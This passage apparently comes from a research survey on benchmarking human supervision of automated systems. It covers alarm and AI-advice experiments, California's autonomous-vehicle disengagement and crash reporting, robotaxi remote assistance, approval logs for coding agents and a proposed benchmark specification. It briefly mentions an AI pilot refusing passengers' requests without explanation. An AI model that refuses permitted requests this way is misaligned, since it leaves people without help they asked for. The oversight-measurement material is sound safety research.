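In a chemical plant, the hazard may develop over minutes rather than seconds, and the operator's problem is often to find the important alarm among many. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment with 92 people, mostly students of chemical engineering. They ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms, in one of four groups:

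| Group | Alarms | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without priorities | Procedures on paper |
| 2 | With priorities | Procedures on paper |
| 3 | With priorities | Procedures on the screen |
| 4 | With priorities | Procedures on the screen and advice from an AI system |

After an hour of training, participants dealt with three seeded failures of increasing difficulty. In the first, the pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and they had to operate a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the valve itself failed, and they had to discover this and switch to a backup. In the third, a temperature controller and the manual control for the cooling water both failed, so they had to monitor the reactor until the repair.

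The group without alarm priorities had longer reaction and response times than the others. Its members also opened more screens than necessary and acknowledged more alarms. Some followed the wrong procedure first and returned to the right one only after the wrong one had failed. The comparison between the first two groups is fairly clean because only the alarm display differs, but Amazu and colleagues publish no times or significance tests in this paper, which focuses on practical lessons.

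Priorities only partly solved the problem. In the third scenario, participants had to call a superior, who told them to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them did. A test that assumed people would follow such an instruction would have overestimated how quickly they dealt with the reactor.

Participants used the AI system's advice selectively. Many preferred the ordinary procedures, and some turned to the advice only when they had no time to work through them. Several didn't notice a suggestion at first, and others skipped important steps while following one. When people consulted both the procedures and the advice, they sometimes saw conflicts and stopped using the AI system. The theoretical benefit of a second pair of eyes, discussed earlier, therefore depends on whether operators look at the advice and find it compatible with what they already know.

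Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the advice until operators ask for it, so that they rely on their own judgment first. This would reduce clutter and perhaps dependence on the system, but it would be less helpful to operators who have misunderstood the situation, because they wouldn't know they needed advice.

One mistake was due purely to design. A participant who wanted to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button because both buttons were blue. In a log, this would look like a decisive intervention by the operator.

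Researchers measured situation awareness slightly differently across groups. They asked most participants questions around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, without pausing the simulation. In the group with AI advice, the first question could come as early as the 2nd minute because the system made suggestions earlier. Some participants found the questions intrusive when they were busy. If the questions slowed participants down or drew their attention to an alarm, this happened at different times in different groups.

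### What the simulator studies have in common

Each of the four experiments on safeguards leaves out at least one of the quantities that a benchmark for human supervision would need:

| Study | Intervention | Response latency | Workload | Failure recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | By the filter on the driver, with time and size | No | No | No, automatic reset |
| Guler and colleagues | No | No | Ratings | No |
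| Agbeyibor and colleagues | By the person on the AI pilot, as a count | No | Ratings and heart rate variability | No |
| Amazu and colleagues | Described, without a rate | Compared, without figures | Measured, without published results | Described, without a rate |

Takeover research can't simply supply the missing data on response latency, because its drivers mostly had to act themselves, whereas a racing driver with a good filter can safely respond late. To find out how late, researchers would have to time both the driver and the filter in the same experiment.

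The studies agree most about what people dislike. Racing drivers felt less in control when a filter suddenly replaced their input, passengers resented an AI pilot that refused requests without giving a reason, and control-room operators abandoned advice that seemed to contradict their procedures. This matters for safety because people can often switch a safeguard off. Oh and colleagues mention lane-keeping systems that reduce lane departures but make the car bounce between the markings, so some drivers disable them. A gentler filter might therefore prevent more accidents over a year of driving even if it does no better in a ten-minute session. None of the four experiments lasted long enough to test this, and none let participants turn the safeguard off.

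## Records and accident reports from deployed systems

Automated cars that drive on public roads every day meet rare hazards that a two-hour experiment would probably miss, and the people who supervise them have months to become bored or overconfident. But nobody controls when a hazard appears, and most records begin only after someone notices a problem. California has collected such records since 2014 from companies that test these cars.

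### What counted as a disengagement

Until the rules changed in 2026, these companies sent the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly report on disengagements. For a car with a test driver, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as the end of autonomous mode because the technology detects a failure or because safe operation requires the driver to take control immediately. Companies reported the cause of each disengagement, who initiated it and the type of road, as well as how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode.

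Companies can judge differently what safe operation requires. If a test driver hears a siren and takes over as a precaution, although the car might have pulled over by itself, one company could report this as a disengagement and another could leave it out.

Apple changed its reporting threshold midway through a reporting period. According to its letter to the DMV, which AppleInsider describes, Apple's cars drove 24,604 miles up to June 2018. Drivers took control 40,198 times and the software disengaged 36,359 times, for a total of about three disengagements per mile. From July, Apple counted only "important" disengagements, meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It had 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The rate fell by a factor of more than 6,000, and nearly all of this drop must come from the new definition. MacRumors' *Apple's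 Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) notes that Apple would rank much better if other companies used similar thresholds.

In a separate letter, Apple complained to the DMV that subjective elements in the rules led to inconsistent reports. It proposed a measure that would include prevented crashes, but these can't be observed.

Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, tried to estimate them. Fortune (2016) reports that the company replayed 69 safety-related takeovers in a simulator to find out what the car would have done without the driver. The car would have touched another object in 13 cases, and in 10 of those the software would have been at fault. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, put Google's total distance at 424,331 miles, so the same driving gives three very different rates:

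| What counts | Events | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related takeovers by test drivers | 69 | 6,150 |
| Takeovers that prevented contact | 13 | 32,600 |
| Prevented contacts that would have been the software's fault | 10 | 42,400 |

The other 56 takeovers weren't necessarily needless. Google attributed them to problems such as recognising traffic lights and yielding to pedestrians.

Replaying takeovers in simulation is one of the few ways to estimate from field data how many failures a supervisor prevented. The estimate depends on a model of how everyone nearby would have behaved, and Google had a commercial interest in the result. 4brad's blog post *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* explains that Waymo later left out disengagements if its simulations showed that nothing bad would have happened. According to the post, this is probably the right approach, because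 drivers should feel free to take over whenever they have doubts. That is a good reason not to count needless takeovers against a company, but if only one company filters its reports this way, its rate is no longer comparable with the others.

### Miles per disengagement as a league table

Journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019, The Robot Report put Baidu first with 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo with 13,219 and Cruise with 12,221. A year earlier, Waymo (2019) had publicised its rate of one disengagement per 11,017 miles. Claims Journal (2020) reports that after Baidu overtook it, Waymo argued that the measure provided no relevant insight into what its system could do.

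Waymo wasn't alone in criticizing disengagement figures, though the timing of its criticism looks convenient. Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service, although his company's miles per disengagement had risen by 134% in 2019. The regulator, the California DMV, had already warned that the reports were not intended to compare companies.

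Even with a common definition, such a ranking could be largely due to luck. For example, a hypothetical company with six disengagements in 108,300 miles also averages one every 18,050 miles, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles, which includes the figures for both Waymo and Cruise. Companies can also improve their rate by testing on easier roads, or by discouraging drivers from taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

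An anonymous former remote operator for Waymo claimed in 2021 to have disengaged the driving system and intervened around 30 times a day. In a letter, the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey contrasts this claim with the 21 disengagements that Waymo reported for more than 600,000 miles in 2020. Both figures could be true, because Waymo filtered its disengagements before reporting them and California's reports cover only tests on the state's public roads. Many of the operator's interventions may also have been routine help that did not meet the definition of a disengagement.

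### How fast test drivers took over

Some of the early reports also contain response latencies. Dixit and colleagues analysed the latencies reported from September 2014 to November 2015. For that period, the DMV defined reaction time as the time from the alert about a failure until the driver took manual control. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times, but other companies gave only limits such as "less than 1 second", which the researchers could not use.

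The drivers' mean response time across 652 system failures was 0.84 seconds, close to the shortest mean takeover time in the simulator studies discussed earlier. They had formal training, their job was to stay alert, and the Mercedes-Benz cars disengaged almost once per mile, which probably explains much of this speed.

The measurement also leaves out the time the car needed to detect its own failure, and any hazard for which it gave no alert. For Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation of 0.90 seconds was larger than the mean, so some responses must have taken much longer than average.

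Dixit and colleagues found that takeover times increased with the miles driven, and suggest that this was because drivers had come to trust the cars more. They also found that months with more automatic disengagements per mile had more takeovers on the driver's own initiative, with a correlation of 0.73. They suggest that trust explains this too, since drivers who have experienced failures may intervene more readily. This is plausible, but a difficult route or a month of bad weather could increase both numbers without any change in trust. An experiment could separate these explanations by exposing drivers on the same route to different failure rates.

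By September 2024, the reporting rule no longer required reports to include takeover time. The other reported data was also laborious to analyse. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, had to check it by hand and convert it before statistical analysis.

### California's new reports

The California DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, that dropped disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that the reports provided no meaningful safety insights because companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The old definition was narrower, covering only deactivations prompted by a detected failure or a safety need. Apple's early count fits the DMV's description better than the old definition does.

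California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces the yearly count with monthly reports, which correspond more closely to the quantities in a benchmark:

| Report | What counts | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction | Intervention by a person |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car is stuck in a travel lane until a person drives or retrieves it | Failure recovery |
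| Braking events | The car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | Intervention by software |
| Distance | Miles in autonomous mode | Exposure |

These duties start 120 days after the rules take effect, or on August 26, 2026, if the rules took effect on the day of adoption. According to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), all the reports except those on braking also cover cars with deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service. This closes a large gap in disengagement reports, which covered over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, but no driving under deployment permits.

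Companies must now report system failures regardless of what their simulations predict, so they can no longer filter the count as Waymo did. But they still have some discretion over what counts as a failure. The definition covers malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably, including degraded performance. If every component works and the car still merges at a dangerous moment, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. Companies also don't have to include the driver's takeover time in the new report, although the DMV can request sensor data from up to 30 seconds before a failure.

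The immobilization report is the best new source on failure recovery. For each event, it lists the number of minutes until a person drove the car, the earlier attempts to move it and the method that worked. Previously, the DMV learned of such events only from the news and social media. San Francisco's transportation authority complained in 2023 that cars had blocked lanes for anywhere from minutes to hours. It believed the known cases were a fraction of the total, because few people were on the streets late at night to see them.

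The reports may still omit easy recoveries. A car that starts moving again after a remote assistant's advice may not count as immobilized, because nobody had to drive or retrieve it. However, the form lists a remote assistant's command as one of the ways of moving the car. If one company includes these cases and another doesn't, the first will appear to recover much faster.

Braking reports include the distance and closing speed between the car and the object when braking began, which is enough to estimate roughly how much longer a supervisor would have had to act if the software had done nothing. Suppose the car is 25 m from a stopped van and closing at 10 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop, so the supervisor would have had another 1.5 seconds. Companies must also name the type of object, and the cases they label "no recognized object" would be a good place to look for false alarms.

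Researchers could use these reports to compare how often test drivers take over with how often software brakes hard, but the comparison wouldn't show which is the better safeguard. The reports record takeovers when the driving system has failed, so drivers may face the harder cases. A hazard that the software resolves by braking may never require a takeover. Hard braking can also cause accidents. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints about inappropriate hard braking and several rear-end collisions, and closed the case after a software recall.

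### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi without a test driver can ask a person for help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote assistants answer specific requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice. About 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as overseeing the fleet, which suggests more supervision than Waymo claims to provide.

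That is one assistant for every 43 cars, although some cars will be parked or charging. Waymo reports over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour that an assistant is on duty. These figures are consistent with very different rates of requests for help. If each request took one minute, an assistant who was busy 70% of the time would handle 42 requests an hour, more than one per ride, while an assistant who was busy 5% of the time would handle three an hour, or one for every 11 rides.

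Senator Markey's office asked seven companies directly. According to Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Most did provide figures for the delay between car and assistant:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
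| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

These are network delays, so they cover only a small part of response latency. If the delay is the same in both directions, a message and its answer spend a total of 0.3 seconds in transit with Waymo's US staff and 0.5 seconds with its staff abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels about 4 m in 0.3 seconds and 7 m in 0.5 seconds. The difference matters for someone who steers remotely, which Tesla's staff can do at up to 10 mph. For someone who advises a stationary car, it is probably minor compared with the seconds needed to understand the scene, which the figures in the table don't include.

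Waymo's figures are also medians, so half of its messages take longer. The new California rules require companies to write a safety case, the structured argument that a car is acceptably safe, that describes the average and maximum delay and the response times for remote assistance.

The rules require remote staff who know the car's situation to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objected to a draft that did not require companies to report whether they met this limit. It asked for monthly figures on how many calls connected within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes.

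Many cars can also need help at the same time, which the simple queueing models discussed earlier leave out. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets.

The companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office doubts this because of a case examined by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. A Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether the connection was slow, but it has no evidence that either contributed. The problem may simply be that a car that requests help because it can't interpret a scene has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

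### What an approval rate can't show

Users of coding agents and other software agents face the reverse situation, in which the machine proposes an action and the person accepts or rejects it. Logs of these decisions are easy to collect, but a high approval rate is compatible with a good agent and with an inattentive user. Consider two invented logs of 1,000 requests each:

| | Good agent, careful user | Poor agent, inattentive user |
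|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10 | 100 |
| Harmful requests rejected | 9 | 15 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 11 | 5 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests approved | 1 | 85 |

Both logs have the same approval rate, but 85 times as many harmful actions get through in the second. Telling them apart requires seeding harmful requests or reviewing a sample afterwards, as with the safety rate in HAS-Bench. Response time is weaker evidence. An approval after half a second suggests that the user hasn't read a long command, but an experienced user may recognise a short one at a glance.

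The approval rate also changes with the settings, even when the agent and the user's judgment stay the same. Suppose the careful user lets the agent carry out 900 routine actions without asking, all of them harmless and of a kind the user had always approved. The user now sees only 100 requests and still rejects 20 of them, so the approval rate is 80%.

Interruption rates are similarly ambiguous when a user lets an agent run and stops it only if something looks wrong. As in the robot trials, a low rate doesn't measure how many problems the user missed.

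### Accidents and the time available

Accident reports can show the order of events, which totals leave out. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to an account of the federal investigation quoted in the Assembly's background paper, rounding errors caused a diagnostic check to report an insignificant location mismatch. The driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds.

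A person had less time than that to respond, because steering or braking also takes time. If steering or braking took one second, 1.5 seconds were left. The hypothetical supervisor in the earlier model, with a median latency of 2.5 seconds, would have responded in time in only 15% of such cases. An alert test driver with hands near the wheel would have had a much better chance, judging by the takeover times that Google and Mercedes-Benz reported. The DMV later reinstated the company's permit on condition that a safety driver was in the car.

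Under the old definition, this shutdown was a disengagement and would add one to a yearly total, the same as a disengagement on an empty street with ten seconds to spare.

A recovery benchmark should time how quickly a car stops and also check that its next movement is safe. On October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, but then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A benchmark that stopped timing as soon as the car stood still would record this as a quick recovery.

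The same case casts doubt on records that companies compile themselves. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the part in which the car dragged the pedestrian. Investigators who saw only the first part would have known about the collision and the stop, but not the failure that followed.

### Crash rates without a comparison group

In the 12 months before June 2026, companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Judging whether the cars are becoming safer also requires the number of miles driven, because a growing fleet could have more crashes even if each car improved.

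Comparisons of crash rates per mile can be badly misleading when the rates cover different roads and kinds of crashes. Dixit and colleagues calculated one crash per 47,148 miles for Google's test cars and one per 2.07 million miles for ordinary traffic in California, a 44-fold difference. The figure for ordinary traffic covers only state, US and interstate roads, while test companies had to report every crash on any road. Many of the crashes they reported were minor bumps at low speed, and Google's rate is based on only nine crashes.

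The test driver's contribution is even harder to determine. In three of the 12 crashes the paper lists up to February 2016, a person had switched off autonomous mode moments before the impact. The takeover might have come too late, made the crash less severe or contributed to it. The list doesn't show which, and it can't include crashes that drivers prevented.

Crash records don't show how many collisions human supervisors prevented. In a hypothetical example, two fleets each have five collisions per million miles, but without supervisors the first would have had six and the second 100. Supervisors therefore prevented one collision per million miles in the first fleet and 95 in the second. Takeover counts may not reveal this difference either, because the first fleet's supervisors may intervene needlessly more often.

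Comparing the same fleet before and after a company removes its test drivers doesn't solve this either. California now requires most passenger-car companies to complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before applying to test without one, so there will be data from both periods. But a sensible company removes the driver only once the software has improved, and may start driverless testing on roads where the software performs well. If the crash rate then stays the same, the driver may still have prevented many crashes with the older software.

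## Why results do not compare, and what a standard benchmark should fix

Field records, simulator experiments and small trials can't be combined into one ranking of safeguards. As the comparison of small trials showed, researchers often record different quantities, and even when the quantities match, their tasks, definitions and participants differ. Some of these differences are unavoidable because a delivery robot and a coding agent need different tests, but others are habits that a standard could change.

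### Earlier attempts at common measures

Researchers have been asking for common measures for at least twenty years. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues (2006) proposed a toolkit organised by five kinds of task, such as navigation, that a robot can do under close human direction or on its own. They saw the variety of robot applications as the main difficulty. That variety persisted. A 2013 survey, cited in *A multi-user multi-robot multi-goal multi-device human-robot interaction manipulation benchmark* (2025), found 42 measures: 7 for the human, 6 for the robot and 29 for the whole system. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), including two of the 2006 researchers, proposed measures with a much narrower scope, covering only robots that assess how well they can do a task.

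Precise formulas alone do not make results comparable. Hora de Carvalho proposes mathematical definitions for a benchmark called Δ-EVAL, but the paper's subtitle describes the benchmark as hypothetical, and a formula that nobody has tried on operators may define something that cannot be measured. Results also remain hard to compare if every laboratory builds its own task.

A shared testbed fixes the task as well. The 2025 paper introduces M4Bench, in which one or more people use a web browser to direct 1, 4 or 16 simulated robot arms that sort coloured blocks. The software records completion time, command selection time and errors, and the researchers measure workload with the NASA-TLX. They acknowledge that these measures mainly suit comparisons between similar studies. A more basic gap for safety is that a supervisor who sees a problem can't stop a robot that has received a command, because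 it ignores all others until it has put away the blocks.

### Different deadlines

A one-second delay can be fatal in traffic but makes no difference in code review. Even within one field, a latency figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much time people have to act. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty et al., 2025) presents a simulator for testing software that warns pilots and air traffic controllers of conflicts, such as two aircraft about to use the same runway. Its example assistant gives its first warning after 7.7 seconds on average, and speech recognition alone takes about 5.9 seconds. If the crew had 30 seconds to prevent a collision, the assistant would use 26% of that time. If they had 10 seconds, it would use 77% and leave them 2.3 seconds. Garib and colleagues note that nobody has properly specified how much delay is acceptable in such systems.

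A benchmark should therefore report latency as a share of the time budget:

$$\text{relative latency} = \frac{L}{B}$$

A value above 1 means that the response came too late. A driver who takes 3 of the 4 available seconds to respond has a relative latency of 0.75, while a code reviewer who takes 20 minutes with 8 hours left before release has a relative latency of about 0.04. In a simulator, researchers can find $B$ by replaying a hazard with later and later rescues until a rescue no longer prevents the failure.

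They should still publish $B$ itself, because people can't respond in a tenth of a second, however the benchmark scales the result. A system can also improve its relative latency by lengthening the time budget, as the delivery robot did earlier by driving at half speed. This improves safety without making the supervisor faster.

The consequences of missing a deadline also differ between systems. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses a distinction from computer engineering between hard real-time systems, in which every deadline is binding; firm ones, in which a late result is useless; and soft ones, in which a delay only makes the result worse. The proportion of late responses matters most for a robot in front of a van, while the average delay may be more informative for a coding agent waiting for approval.

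One task can't cover this range. A benchmark might use four task families:

| Task family | Typical time budget | Can someone undo the damage? | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot at a crossing | Seconds | No | Often none |
| Robot arm with fragile objects | Seconds to a minute | Partly | Request for help |
| Chemical plant | Minutes | Partly | Many alarms |
| Coding agent with access to company data | Minutes to hours | Usually, with backups | Request for approval |

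In this selection, the fastest task also has the least warning and the worst damage. If a safeguard did well in the plant and badly at the crossing, researchers couldn't tell whether speed, warning or damage was responsible. Each family should therefore vary at least one of these properties, for example by giving supervisors at the crossing either 3 or 10 seconds, with and without an alert. M4Bench is a good model because researchers can independently change the number of users, robots and goals and the type of controls.

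### One log for every definition

New definitions of intervention keep appearing. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) reports that drivers intervened 54.7% of the time with an ordinary assistance system and 23.0% of the time with one that learns from them. These figures include the whole time a driver's adjustment to the set speed stays active, so a single adjustment can count as ten minutes of intervention. Adjustments that the learning system carries over from an earlier drive don't count. This makes sense for measuring how much drivers still have to correct, but the percentages aren't comparable with the share of time a supervisor spends steering a robot.

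Smaller choices in how a metric is calculated also affect results. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) divides human steps by agent steps, whereas Wu and colleagues divide human steps by all steps. With 20 human steps and 80 agent steps, the results are 25% and 20%. *AURA* (2026), which tests shared control for urban navigation, calculates how its results change if every takeover lasts 1, 2 or 3 seconds instead of 0.2. With longer takeovers, the same robot has fewer takeovers but spends more time under human control. Ai and colleagues average over episodes in their main results but pool all time steps when they compare operators.

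There are good reasons for most of these choices, so a standard that imposed one formula would probably fail. It would be better to require an event log from which anyone can calculate every version. The log would need at least these fields:

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Trial | Software versions, scenario, random seed, safeguard settings, anonymous code and experience of the supervisor, position in the session |
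| Exposure | Start and end of the trial, reason for ending, distance, tasks attempted, harmless events that resemble hazards |
| Hazard | Type, severity, start, last moment for prevention, seeded or not |
| Control | For each time step, the machine's proposed action, the person's command, the action that took effect, and who or what had control |
| Alerts | Time, content, recipient |
| Person | First look (with an eye tracker), first input, moment the input takes effect, release of control |
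| Failure and recovery | Start of the failure, arrival in a safe state, return to useful work, source of help, any recurrence |
| Workload | Waiting requests, responses to a second task, answer to each rating question |

With such a log, readers could have recalculated Apple's two disengagement counts under one definition instead of guessing how much of the 6,000-fold drop was real.

The log is also useful when a definition does not fit. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the safety of AI systems that predict the consequences of their actions, proposes exact start and end points for three times. Detection latency runs from the start of the hazard to the first alert that someone can act on. Intervention latency runs from that alert until a brake, stop or human takeover has taken effect. Recovery time runs from when the system enters an unsafe or degraded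 mode until it is back in a safe state and its normal operating mode.

In the invented sidewalk example, the safety filter began to brake one second before the robot called for help, so its intervention latency is −1 second. The definition only works if an alert comes first, which is often not the case with hybrid safeguards. Researchers who have the timestamps can measure the filter's latency from the start of the hazard instead.

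Someone still has to decide when a hazard starts. The van could become a hazard when its reversing lights come on, when it starts to move or when it reaches the sidewalk. A scripted scenario can record all three moments. For unplanned hazards, Wang and colleagues want an external judge to set the start time so that developers can't choose one that makes their results look better.

Logs can't supply data that a study didn't collect. *HATS* (2026) describes a system for controlling several robot arms, which an operator can stop by voice. Its workload results come from a simplified NASA-TLX, so readers can't calculate the full score. The paper also describes interventions as immediate once the software has recognised the speech, which leaves out the time the operator needs to notice the problem and speak.

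### Experts, students and authors

A benchmark can reduce the differences between experienced operators and students by giving everyone the same training and then a qualifying test, such as stopping the robot in time in eight of ten practice hazards. The test excludes people who haven't understood the controls, but also slow people whom a company might well hire, so laboratories should report how many participants failed it. Researchers who developed a safeguard shouldn't supervise it in the scored trials, since their expectations can affect the result.

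People who pass will still differ in skill. Laboratories can measure these differences if they all use the same reference task and it doesn't involve the system under test. One candidate is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA computer task in which a person keeps a cursor on a target, watches gauges, manages fuel tanks and responds to radio messages at the same time.

Suppose supervisors using the same safeguard prevent 70% of failures in one laboratory and 85% in another. The second group scores 20 points higher on the reference task. Within each laboratory, people who score 10 points higher prevent 5 percentage points more failures. Skill would then account for about 10 of the 15 percentage points, and the laboratories should look for other causes of the remaining 5. If reference scores didn't predict performance within either laboratory, adjusting for them would be pointless. A short,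 busy reference task may also be a poor predictor of how well someone pays attention during two uneventful hours.

Equipment can affect results as much as the people using it. In the 50-participant M4Bench study, people did worse on four quantitative measures with an eye tracker and muscle sensors than with a mouse and keyboard or with gamepads. The benchmark should therefore keep the screen, controls and network delay the same across tests, unless a developer submits them as part of the safeguard.

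### Sixty trials without a failure

In an invented test, ten supervisors each face six seeded hazards, and none of the 60 trials ends in a failure. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a run of $n$ trials without failure would have only a 5% chance:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 independent trials it is 4.9%. But trials by the same person are rarely independent, since someone who is slow once will probably be slow again. If $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the trials contain roughly as much information as

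$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 60 trials are worth only 30, and the upper bound rises to 9.5%. Recruiting more people helps far more than repeating trials:

| Test without failures, correlation 0.2 | Total trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 6 trials each | 60 | 9.5% |
| 10 people, 60 trials each | 600 | 6.2% |
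| 100 people, 6 trials each | 600 | 1.0% |

The correction is approximate, and researchers can't estimate the correlation from a test in which nobody fails. They could take it from an earlier test with failures, or report the bound for several plausible values. Reporting each latency as a share of the time budget also helps. If all 60 responses used less than half of the budget, the result is much more reassuring than if 20 of them used over 90%.

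Small tests with failures are just as uncertain. *HATS* reports that 90% of interventions succeeded in its collision tests, with only one failure, which implies ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. The system failed every time without human supervision, so the intervention clearly helped, but ten attempts are too few to tell whether it works 90% of the time or 60%. Comparing two good safeguards takes many more trials.

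### Hazards that supervisors expect

If a delivery robot meets a serious hazard once in 20 hours, a two-hour session at the realistic rate will usually contain none, and a hundred participants would see about ten in total. Researchers therefore raise the rate, perhaps to six per hour, which gives each participant twelve.

A test with a raised hazard rate is likely to overstate how many hazards supervisors would catch at work, because a sensible supervisor intervenes more readily when hazards are common. Supervisors who expect a hazard every ten minutes probably also watch more closely.

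A benchmark should use both rates. Most participants would work at the raised rate, which provides enough data to compare safeguards. A smaller group would supervise for several hours and meet a single hazard near the end. If 90% of people caught the hazard at the raised rate and 60% at the realistic rate, the 90% could not be used to forecast performance on the street. With 100 people in the second group, the 60% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop that large, though this part of the test is expensive. Results at the raised rate might still rank safeguards correctly if supervisors' attention drops by about the same amount with each safeguard at the realistic rate, but that's doubtful for a safeguard that makes supervision especially boring.

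Seeding also distorts the mix of hazards. Wang and colleagues warn against oversampling dangerous events without a method for recovering their real frequency. Suppose supervisors miss 2% of ordinary hazards and 30% of unusual ones. A benchmark with equal numbers of both would give an overall miss rate of 16%, but if only 5% of hazards on the street are unusual, the expected miss rate there is 3.4%. Reweighting the results by real frequency corrects the mix but doesn't remove the effect of supervisors expecting hazards.

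Some of the seeded failures should affect the safeguard itself. Wang and colleagues recommend delaying alerts, disabling monitors and making backup controllers unavailable.

### A benchmark specification

The benchmark would combine the four task families and the event log with five results:

| Quantity | Main result | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Hit rate and false-alarm rate, separately for the person and the algorithm | Interventions per hour, share of time, who intervened on whom |
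| Response latency | Proportion of required responses that miss the deadline, including people who never respond | Median and 95th percentile of relative latency, time from the hazard and from the request |
| Workload | Share of the shift occupied, including watching | Second-task results, all six NASA-TLX ratings |
| Failure recovery | Unrecovered failures per 100 hours | Time to a safe state and to useful work, damage in the meantime |
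| Task success | Tasks completed per hour | Tasks that an intervention spoiled |

Many benchmarks leave out task success. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found that 24 of 40 safety benchmarks for software agents report only safety. They recommend a joint measure of safety and usefulness. Wang and colleagues would instead report the two separately or plot one against the other, to avoid arbitrary weights. Separate results are better here because a combined score can favour the more dangerous system, as in the earlier example of two robot fleets.

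Every task also needs three simple baselines: a machine with no safeguard, one that stops at the first sign of danger, and one that calls the supervisor whenever it is unsure. If a machine with a new safeguard completes no more deliveries than the one that stops, or saves the supervisor no work compared with the one that calls, the safeguard has little value even if it prevents every collision.

Some scenarios should remain hidden. If developers know that a van will reverse out of the third driveway, they can tune the filter to that van, perhaps without meaning to. Changing only the random seed would help little because the streets and vehicles would stay the same. Wang and colleagues recommend separate results for new routes, maps and objects. An independent organisation would have to run the hidden scenarios, replace them regularly and recruit supervisors who haven't seen them. This is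 probably the hardest part of the specification to fund.

Finally, each result would come with what Wang and colleagues call a benchmark card, which lists the versions of the task and software, the definition and severity of each hazard, the amount of exposure, the random seeds and the rules for stopping a trial. Li and colleagues catalogued 45 benchmarks and related resources, and 26 of them lack at least one basic item, such as the number of tasks or tools.

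### Three tiers of supervisors

Testing every version of a safeguard with professional operators would be too expensive. Garib and colleagues make this point about aviation, where test facilities are costly and pilots and controllers have little time. A benchmark could therefore have three tiers:

| Tier | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | Thousands of runs to find obvious faults | Behaviour depends on the script or model |
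| Remote participants | Hundreds of people with real response latencies | Different screens, connections and distractions |
| Trained operators | Long shifts on working equipment | Few people, high cost |

The simulated humans should use latencies from the other two tiers, including the clusters of slow responses described earlier. The software for remote participants largely exists, since M4Bench runs in a browser and people can join over the internet.

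The cheaper tiers are only useful if they rank systems in roughly the same order as the trained operators. SIMPLER, a simulator for robot arms, applies this kind of test to robots. As Singh and colleagues describe it, researchers run the same control policies in matching simulated and real tasks and check whether the rankings agree. The benchmark could do the same with supervisors and measure agreement with Kendall's tau:

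$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

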